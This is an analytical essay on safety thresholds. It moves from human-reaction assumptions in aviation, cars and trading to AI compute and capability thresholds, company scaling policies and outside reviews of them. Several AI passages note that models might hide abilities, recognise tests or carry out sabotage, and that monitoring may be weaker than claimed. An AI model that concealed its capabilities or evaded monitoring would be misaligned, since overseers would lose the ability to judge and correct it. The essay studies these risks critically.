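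The three seconds were poor evidence of how quickly airline crews react. Under the FAA's guidance, test pilots must wait at least that long before they start to recover the aircraft. The delay makes the test more realistic, because test pilots know that something is about to go wrong, but it does not show that an airline crew would usually react within three seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, quotes an international panel of regulators that looked for studies behind the figures and found none.

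In a simulator in 2012, one Boeing test pilot took about four seconds to deal with a runaway stabilizer, with help from a colleague. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned the slower reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

A few seconds made a large difference because MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. If the pilots did nothing, it reached its limit of 2.5 degrees after a little over nine seconds. KNKT found that Boeing had tested mistaken activations in the simulator only up to 0.6 degrees, the limit in an earlier design. MCAS could move the stabilizer that far in about two seconds.

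The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would promptly use the electric trim switches to move the stabilizer back, but the captain began to do that only after MCAS had pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The second time MCAS activated, he took eight seconds. He would have passed a reaction-time test that measured only his first movement.

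He also had to work out what was wrong while other warnings were going off. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigator, explains that the faulty sensor made the control column shake, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off speed and altitude alerts. Boeing's simulator tests had included only the stabilizer's movement. On the Lion Air flight, the first officer took about four minutes to find the right checklist after the captain first asked for an emergency procedure.

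The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. That crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was wrong, about 55 times as long as the assumed four seconds. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then switched off the electric trim, and they landed safely. They had enough time only because they kept correcting the stabilizer while they worked out what was happening.

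That was hard to keep up, because MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot stopped using the trim switches. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. Boeing had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, because it assumed pilots would correct each of them. But even if a crew has a 99% chance of correcting each activation well enough, and the chances are independent, it has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 activations.

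The Ethiopian Airlines crash shows that knowing the right response may not be enough. After the first crash, the FAA had told pilots to switch off the electric trim if MCAS misbehaved. Flight recorder data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did so after the second activation. By then the plane was trimmed so far nose-down that they had to keep pulling hard on the column. They appear to have turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

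Before letting the aircraft fly again in late 2020, the FAA required Boeing to change the software. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot push the nose down further than pilots can counter with the column alone. The NTSB had recommended that the FAA develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, and use them for all new designs.

### Cars

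Carmakers also face less strict safety requirements for failures that drivers can handle. Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, engineers score each possible malfunction for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4, based on how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous), and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers would find it hardest to avoid harm). A higher total means stricter safety requirements.

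| Total score | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 10 | Level D, the strictest |
| 9 | Level C |
| 8 | Level B |
| 7 | Level A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality control |

Suppose the power steering could turn the wheel by itself on a highway. A crash could kill people (3), cars spend a lot of time on highways (4), and few drivers could correct a sudden turn (3). The total is 10, so the steering must meet level D. If the motor were so weak that almost anyone could hold the wheel straight, the controllability score would fall to 1 and the required level to B.

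The best controllability score requires that at least 99% of drivers be able to avoid harm, and the middle score requires at least 90%. These figures are hard to test. A test of 20 drivers would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures if only 86% of drivers could cope. To show with similar confidence that 99% could cope, engineers would need to test about 300 drivers without a failure. The standard's guidance accepts 20 successes out of 20 as reasonable support for the middle score but acknowledges that testing for the best score may be impractical. Engineers therefore often rely on expert judgment to assign the best score, even though it reduces the safety requirements the most.

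Many faults develop too quickly for any driver to react, so the standard also sets a time limit for the car. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a dangerous event if nothing intervened. The car must detect the fault and respond within that time. For example, if a steering fault could become dangerous in 100 milliseconds, and the car needs 40 to detect it and 30 to cut power to the motor, the margin is 30 milliseconds. This is the same calculation as for the burst pipe, but engineers can measure each part of it on a test bench.

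Rules for automated driving allow time for the driver to react. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that can drive a car on highways at up to 130 kilometers an hour while the driver does something else, such as watching a film on the car's screen. When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over and switches the film off. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins to slow to a stop, usually no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.

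At 130 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 360 meters in those 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 meters per second squared, normally the most the regulation allows in such a stop, takes another nine seconds and about 160 meters. For an event the system can foresee, such as the end of the highway, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before getting there. At this speed, that means more than half a kilometer ahead.

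Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in experiments to take over, but not for all. Bo Zhang and her colleagues pooled 129 experiments in 2019 and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average. Many of those experiments involved an urgent situation, with an obstacle ahead, which makes people react faster. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton instead let 26 drivers in a simulator take over at their own pace, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds.

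Drivers may also hold the wheel for some time before they are driving well. Natasha Merat and her colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. An average of three seconds therefore understates the response time, because the slowest drivers take longer than that to take the wheel and because the average leaves out the time drivers then need to steady their steering.

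The United Nations regulation can allow for slow drivers because the car stops by itself if they don't take over. The system must also brake or swerve without the driver if a collision is imminent, so safety doesn't depend on a distracted person reacting in time. Stopping is still risky because a car that cannot reach the shoulder may stop in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is still able to respond. It must detect at least two signs of this within 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, or warn the driver. The car must ask the driver to take over if the warning continues for 15 seconds, if the driver unbuckles the seat belt, or if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. Few other credited responses are checked so continuously.

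In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own software was in control, and counted on a safety driver to intervene instead. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the driver was looking down for most of that time and looked up only about a second before the crash. An alert driver might well have had enough time to avoid it.

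### Automated trading

Computers can place thousands of stock orders before a person notices the first one. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has therefore required brokers to automatically check each order before it reaches an exchange and block it if it exceeds preset financial limits or appears to be a mistake. Brokers may not rely only on staff who review trades afterward.

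Knight Capital, then one of the largest US stock traders, showed what could happen without effective limits. In July 2012, a technician installed new trading software on seven of the company's eight servers but missed the eighth. On August 1, orders meant for the new software reactivated an old, unused program on that server. The program was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but it kept sending orders because engineers had, years earlier, moved the code that tracked how much had been filled.

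While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.2 billion of others it did not own. The mistake cost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. Knight nearly went bankrupt and soon had to sell itself to a competitor.

Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error that included the old program's name. The company hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. As at Three Mile Island, people then used some of the time they had to make things worse. Once trading began, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old program to run on those too.

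Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected these trades, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. Its staff had to notice the growing positions on a screen that gave no automatic alerts. Knight built up positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the orders in roughly one second. In 2013 the SEC fined the company $12 million in the agency's first case under the 2010 rule.

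The European Union's rules, in force since January 2018, are more detailed. Firms that trade by algorithm must have automatic limits on the price, value and number of their orders. They must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all outstanding orders, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The US rule requires the limits but doesn't specifically mention kill switches, although US exchanges offer them.

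A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it, so the limits matter more when losses grow by the second. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of stocks but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader got a pop-up with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss the pop-up without reading them all. The bank's algorithm sold $1.4 billion of stocks, and European share prices briefly fell, before the trader canceled the order. British regulators later fined Citigroup about £62 million, partly because it had no block that would have rejected the whole order.

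### Measured, assumed and automatic

The rules differ in how much they depend on human reactions and in how well anyone has measured those reactions.

| Case | Reaction the rules count on | Evidence for it | Automatic protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | People leave within minutes or hours | Deaths in past failures | Little |
| Hospital alarms | Staff respond within minutes | Mostly judgment; later studies found slow responses | Required in some equipment |
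| 737 MAX, as first certified | Pilots respond in about four seconds | Assumption; a Boeing test cast doubt on it | None against a faulty sensor |
| Faults in ordinary cars | Most drivers keep control | Small tests and judgment | For faults too fast for drivers |
| Automated driving | Most drivers take over within about 10 seconds | Many simulator studies | The car stops by itself |
| Automated trading | Staff notice problems and use the kill switch | Little | Limits block orders |

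The biggest failure came from an assumption that Boeing could have tested. It had simulators and pilots, and a 2012 result suggested that some crews would need longer than the assumed four seconds. Boeing could have repeated the test with ordinary airline pilots and all the alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. Officials responsible for dams or reactors have a better excuse because they can't stage a realistic disaster, but they can at least time their drills and compare the results with how long the flood or fire would take.

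Good measurements also don't guarantee that people will have enough time. At Johnstown, people had about three hours and mostly stayed where they were. The crew that survived the MCAS fault touched the controls within seconds but needed minutes to understand the fault. In both cases, understanding or believing the warning took longest, and a simple reaction-time test doesn't measure that step.

Where harm can grow within seconds, regulators have mostly stopped relying on people alone. Before Knight's loss, they already required automatic limits on trading, and before automated lane keeping reached the roads, they required that the car be able to stop itself. For the 737 MAX, they required similar limits only after two crashes. But automation is not always safer. MCAS was itself an automatic system, and it crashed two aircraft because it acted on readings from a faulty sensor.

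An automatic limit is easiest to justify when its errors do little harm. If a trading limit blocks a legitimate order, someone loses a little money. But someone could run into a car that stops on a highway for no good reason, so its designers have to be more careful about false alarms. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so the FAA had Boeing limit how far MCAS could push the nose down. That way, pilots could still overcome it even if they were slow to understand why it had activated.

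## Can AI safeguards scale with a model's capability?

Regulators can base nuclear rules on a reactor's heat output and dam rules on the harm a flood would do downstream. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much harm an AI model could do, so lawmakers and companies use two substitutes. A *compute threshold* applies once a developer has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. A *capability threshold* applies once a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The main AI safety laws use compute thresholds, and the leading developers use capability thresholds.

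### Compute thresholds

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models, a good estimate is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where tokens are the word fragments that the model learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act but below those in California and New York.

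| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, which the law presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents; larger companies must also publish and follow a safety framework |
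| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same compute and revenue figures as California | Largely the same as California's |

The EU threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. A company can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above the threshold doesn't pose one, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one for other reasons, including its number of users.

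New York's legislature first passed a version of the act without a revenue test. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no such ban.

The revenue test spares small companies a good deal of paperwork, but revenue reflects what a company can afford and doesn't measure its model's capability. California wouldn't require a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales to publish a safety framework, however capable its model.

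Compute's big advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend it as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look. But they call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

Training compute is also becoming a worse proxy for capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 and a third of the EU threshold. V3 still beat Llama 3.1 on most mathematics and coding tests. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the industry, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations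 to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and California's threshold would no longer cover it.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks there in 2026 analyzing internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that it "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason.

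Lawmakers could lower the thresholds to keep up, but the lower thresholds would cover many more harmless models. Regulators can still use a compute threshold to identify the companies worth questioning, but they need to know the models' capabilities to decide what those companies should do.

### From an acceptable risk to a threshold

Koessler and colleagues explain how a capability threshold should follow from a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Analysts work out how a model could lead to harm, find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below it. Other industries often start from an explicit numerical limit. US aviation rules, for instance, aim to keep the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing below one in a billion per flight-hour.

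A simplified example shows the steps. Suppose that 200 people a year seriously try to make a weapon capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 5,000. Suppose also that a government will let AI double that chance but no more. If a model multiplies each person's chance of success by *u* (its "uplift"), and safeguards stop a share *s* of these people from getting its help, then

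added yearly risk = 200 × 0.000001 × (*u* − 1) × (1 − *s*)

| Uplift from the model | Added yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 2 times | 1 in 5,000 | None |
| 5 times | 1 in 1,250 | 75% |
| 20 times | about 1 in 260 | 95% |
| 100 times | about 1 in 50 | 99% |

The capability threshold in this example is an uplift of 2, because a model above that level needs safeguards to stay within the limit. The required safeguards get stricter as the model improves. Filters on a chatbot might stop 95% of attempts through the company's service, but they wouldn't stop anyone who had stolen the weights, so company frameworks pair filters with protection against theft.

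The weak point is the input data. Nobody knows whether the number of people trying each year is closer to 200 or 2,000. If it were 2,000 instead of 200, the threshold would fall from an uplift of 2 to 1.1, and a model with an uplift of 5 would need safeguards that stopped 97.5% of attempts. The limit is also a moral choice. If an attack would kill a million people, this government has accepted 200 more expected deaths a year in exchange for the model's benefits.

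Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They would use the estimates to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on capability tests. They warn that a strict numerical limit on risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates, but point out that without a stated limit, a company can decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit.

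In 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The commitments let them define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and companies have mostly chosen capability.

### Why not protect every model equally?

Strong safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of its *classifiers*, programs that check conversations for dangerous content, added about 24% to the computing cost of running the model. A company would gain almost nothing by paying that for a small model that can't give useful help with a weapon.

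The effect on users may matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that the company's biology filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser filters. The full reply is reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. If every model had such filters, scientists would lose more, and the public would gain little from filtering the weakest models. Some users might also switch to a less careful company, which would make the filters less effective overall.

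Tiers also let safety staff focus on the few models where a mistake could be catastrophic. A company that had to write a full safety argument for each minor release would have less time to check those models.

Small developers benefit because few come near the thresholds. A good AI chip from 2023 might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Startups and universities that train much smaller models can ignore the California and New York laws. Anthropic, which would face the strictest rules under most proposals, also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

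These are good arguments for not requiring heavy safeguards on low-hazard models, but they depend on someone being able to tell those models from high-hazard ones.

### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research center GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on these frameworks.

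The companies' policies differ in how firmly they tie a threshold to a safeguard. The table describes Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as rewritten in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as revised in September 2025.

| Company | Thresholds | What follows when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Planned measures, plus a recommended standard for the whole industry |
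| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, among others | Security matched to the level, and a review of the safety argument before release |

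Anthropic's approach has changed the most. Its early policies defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had a list of required safeguards, and the company promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the levels only as names for protections already in place. The company found fixed lists "overly rigid" for more capable future models, and now asks what a developer should be able to argue about the danger from its systems.

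The February 2026 rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that a model that could automate much of AI research have security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers, roughly "SL4" on a scale from the research organization RAND, and controls that even a company's own chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. The company promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests for dangerous behavior, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4.

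Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

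This argument may be right about the total danger, but it changes what a threshold does. Under the new policy, a model's safeguards depend partly on its hazard and partly on what other companies do. A refinery, by contrast, can't close its fire brigade because a neighboring refinery doesn't have one. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the result was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on. GovAI was more sympathetic and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice.

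A regulator could solve the problem by holding every refinery to the same rule. Anthropic similarly writes that third parties should ideally decide which AI developers need to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### The biology threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company first applied the matching safeguards, known as ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025.

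In one of the tests behind that decision, small groups of people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released the same day, scored 42%, or 1.7 times the internet-only score. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter protections and kept Sonnet 4 at the level below.

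The test had so few participants that the scores for Opus 4 and for the internet group each had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the ratio between them could have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 6. A written plan is also much easier to produce than a weapon. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help, but it did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

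The new safeguards included classifiers that check questions and answers in real time, and more than 100 security measures to make the weights harder to steal. For instance, some kinds of access required two people's approval, and limits on outgoing data would slow anyone trying to copy the weights.

Later evidence suggests that the precaution may have come early. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that AI models from about that time made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. But if a company waits for a trial to show that models help novices, it may already have released one that does. When the possible harm is a pandemic, it is better to add filters a year too early than to add them too late.

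The safeguards also had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers did not run on Anthropic's contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Webull, a brokerage that carries company news, reports that Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. The gap didn't expose the filters' weaknesses to the general public. Still, Anthropic had matched the correct safeguard to the threshold but did not apply it to everyone for 11 months.

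By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, allowing the team to build a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

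That judgment is harder to test than the one in 2025. Anthropic can recruit science graduates and measure how much a model helps them, but it can't easily recruit enough world-leading weapons specialists for a comparison, and it can't let a team finish a weapon. Mowshowitz agreed with the company's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

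### Can testing keep up?

Even a well-designed test measures only what a model can do with the tools and instructions that the testers give it. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that many improvements made after training, such as giving a model a web browser or better ways to break down a problem, helped at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. These improvements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, without a new training run that would prompt another review.

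Developers try to allow for this by leaving a buffer. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for thorough new tests whenever a model's *effective compute*, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after training. Its current policy gives an illustrative baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from hardware and threefold from methods. At that rate, it would grow threefold in six months, which is within the buffer. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. A model could then go well past the buffer before the six-month deadline, although the fourfold trigger should prompt new tests after about four months if someone is tracking effective compute correctly.

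The time since the last test works like a detection delay, and the time needed to build safeguards works like a response time. If a company learns in March that a model crossed a threshold in January, and needs until August to protect the weights against state hackers, it will have gone seven months without the right safeguards.

A company can avoid part of this problem by not releasing the model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefense. Waiting protects the public from misuse, but someone could still steal the model, or it could cause trouble while the company's own staff are using it.

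Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of a full one with each release. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analyzed publicly. Even if progress had doubled in speed, effective compute would grow only about 1.4-fold in 30 days. Thirty days is a sensible limit on the delay, but the period begins when Anthropic makes the determination, not when the model gains the ability.

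Models may also hide what they can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Any of these would make a model look further from a threshold than it is.

### Relying on what models can't yet do

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns *misalignment*, when a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A model reaches this threshold if it is capable enough, and the company relies on it heavily enough, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. In August 2026 Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in February.

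METR checked that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

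The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked publication or removed passages. It did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. If anything, Anthropic's choice not to use its veto makes their criticism more believable.

Anthropic accepts in its policy that the case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations," and it expects developers to add controls, monitoring and evidence about a model's behavior as the risk becomes harder to rule out. This is a reasonable way to start, because a model that can't plan a complicated sabotage doesn't need defenses against one.

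But limited ability is a safeguard that disappears as the company's models improve. At a closed reactor, the fuel gives off less heat every month, so an exemption that was justified at the start becomes safer with time. AI developers are deliberately making their models more capable, so a similar exemption would become less safe. If safeguards improve more slowly than the models, the risk will rise even if nobody relaxes a rule, and according to METR, Anthropic's methods might not detect the increase.

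### Who decides when a model crosses a threshold?

The clearest dispute is about automated research. Anthropic considers its threshold for this crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research. To meet the second condition, progress must be at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and automation must plausibly be a substantial reason for the speedup.

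METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold, which it described as an early warning. In its fuller investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not present this as its official view, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

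METR's estimate of the speedup is uncertain. It ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well short of the twofold increase that the policy requires. The estimate also comes from well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure.

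Anthropic had revised the threshold on July 8, a week before the date its August report covered. It clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company explained that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and admitted that the threshold had proven hard to define. The revision wouldn't settle METR's case, because METR found the overall rate had risen.

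In May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic similarly narrowed its security standard so that the protections no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level was many people getting access to an unfiltered model, and that this was more likely to happen through a way around the filters than through theft by an employee. That may be true, and a company tends to find the flaws in a standard when it is about to apply it. But when a company rewrites a standard it has to meet, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a flaw or making the standard easier to meet.

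Outside reviewers help, but their independence has limits. METR had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR takes no money from AI companies, and its staff held no Anthropic shares during the later investigation. But it depends on the companies for access, and Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since decided that staff in that position must step aside.

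Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from METR's November report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, worsening the dangers. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He also said that he shared many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would report on where it stood against its policy. His concern about helping competitors is legitimate, but it does not rule out showing the evidence to a government inspector in confidence.

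Amodei has defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility, and pointed to the delayed Mythos release as evidence that Anthropic still accepts costly limits. He has also called for the government to have the power to block releases. The California law does not grant that power. It requires a large developer to publish and follow its framework, but lets the developer change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By contrast, the owner of a closed reactor must get the NRC's approval before dropping its sirens.

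## Should AI safeguards depend on how widely a system is deployed?

A model's capabilities limit how much harm it could do, but its developer still decides who can use it and what it can access. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards because it went only to a small number of trusted partners, whom Anthropic had chosen and expected to use it for defense.

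Deployment scope has three parts. *Reach* is how many people or other systems a model affects. *Permissions* are what the model is allowed to do, such as reading files, sending money or running code on a server. *Recoverability* is whether the developer can withdraw or repair the model after something goes wrong.

| Part of scope | Harm that depends on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Harm that adds up person by person | A chatbot gives patients bad medical advice |
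| Permissions | Damage that one user or one agent can do | An agent deletes a company's records |
| Recoverability | Harm that continues after someone discovers it | People keep using a flawed model that its developer can't update |

A system can be deployed to few users with broad permissions, or to many users with narrow ones. A company's internal coding agent might have 200 users and permission to change every program the company runs, while a homework app might have 50 million users and only be able to display text.

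### Rules that count users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social networks, online marketplaces and search engines, sets extra duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Each year, their owners must assess how the services could cause large-scale harm and pay for an independent audit. They must also reduce the risks they find.

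The EU AI Act also includes the number of users among its Annex XIII criteria for designating models below the compute threshold. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end users, and it explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

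Basing safeguards on the number of users makes sense when each additional user adds to the total harm. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice injures one user in 100,000 each year, and a $5 million audit would halve the injuries. The audit would prevent five injuries a year at a service with one million users, at a cost of $1 million each, and 225 at a service with 45 million users, at about $22,000 each. A regulator could reasonably require the audit only for the larger service.

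The same reasoning fails when a few users could do most of the damage. Suppose 100 million people can use a model that is good at hacking, and 100 of them would use it for a destructive attack. The developer then limits the service to 100,000 customers. A random sample of that size would probably include none of the attackers, but attackers have more reason than most people to get in. If half of them succeed, the limit has cut the number of users by 99.9% but the number of attackers by only 50%, so vetting customers would help more than limiting their number.

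Agents make user counts even less informative, because one customer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Counting each business as one user is also misleading, because an accounting firm with three employees and a bank with 20 million customers each add one to the total of 10,000.

User counts can also lag behind growth. The Digital Services Act uses the average number of users over six months, and a service has four months to comply after the Commission designates it. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users worldwide about two months after its launch in November 2022.

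### Vetted access to models that can hack

AI companies have started checking who users are before giving them access to the models best at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access for defensive work to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before less careful people had similar models.

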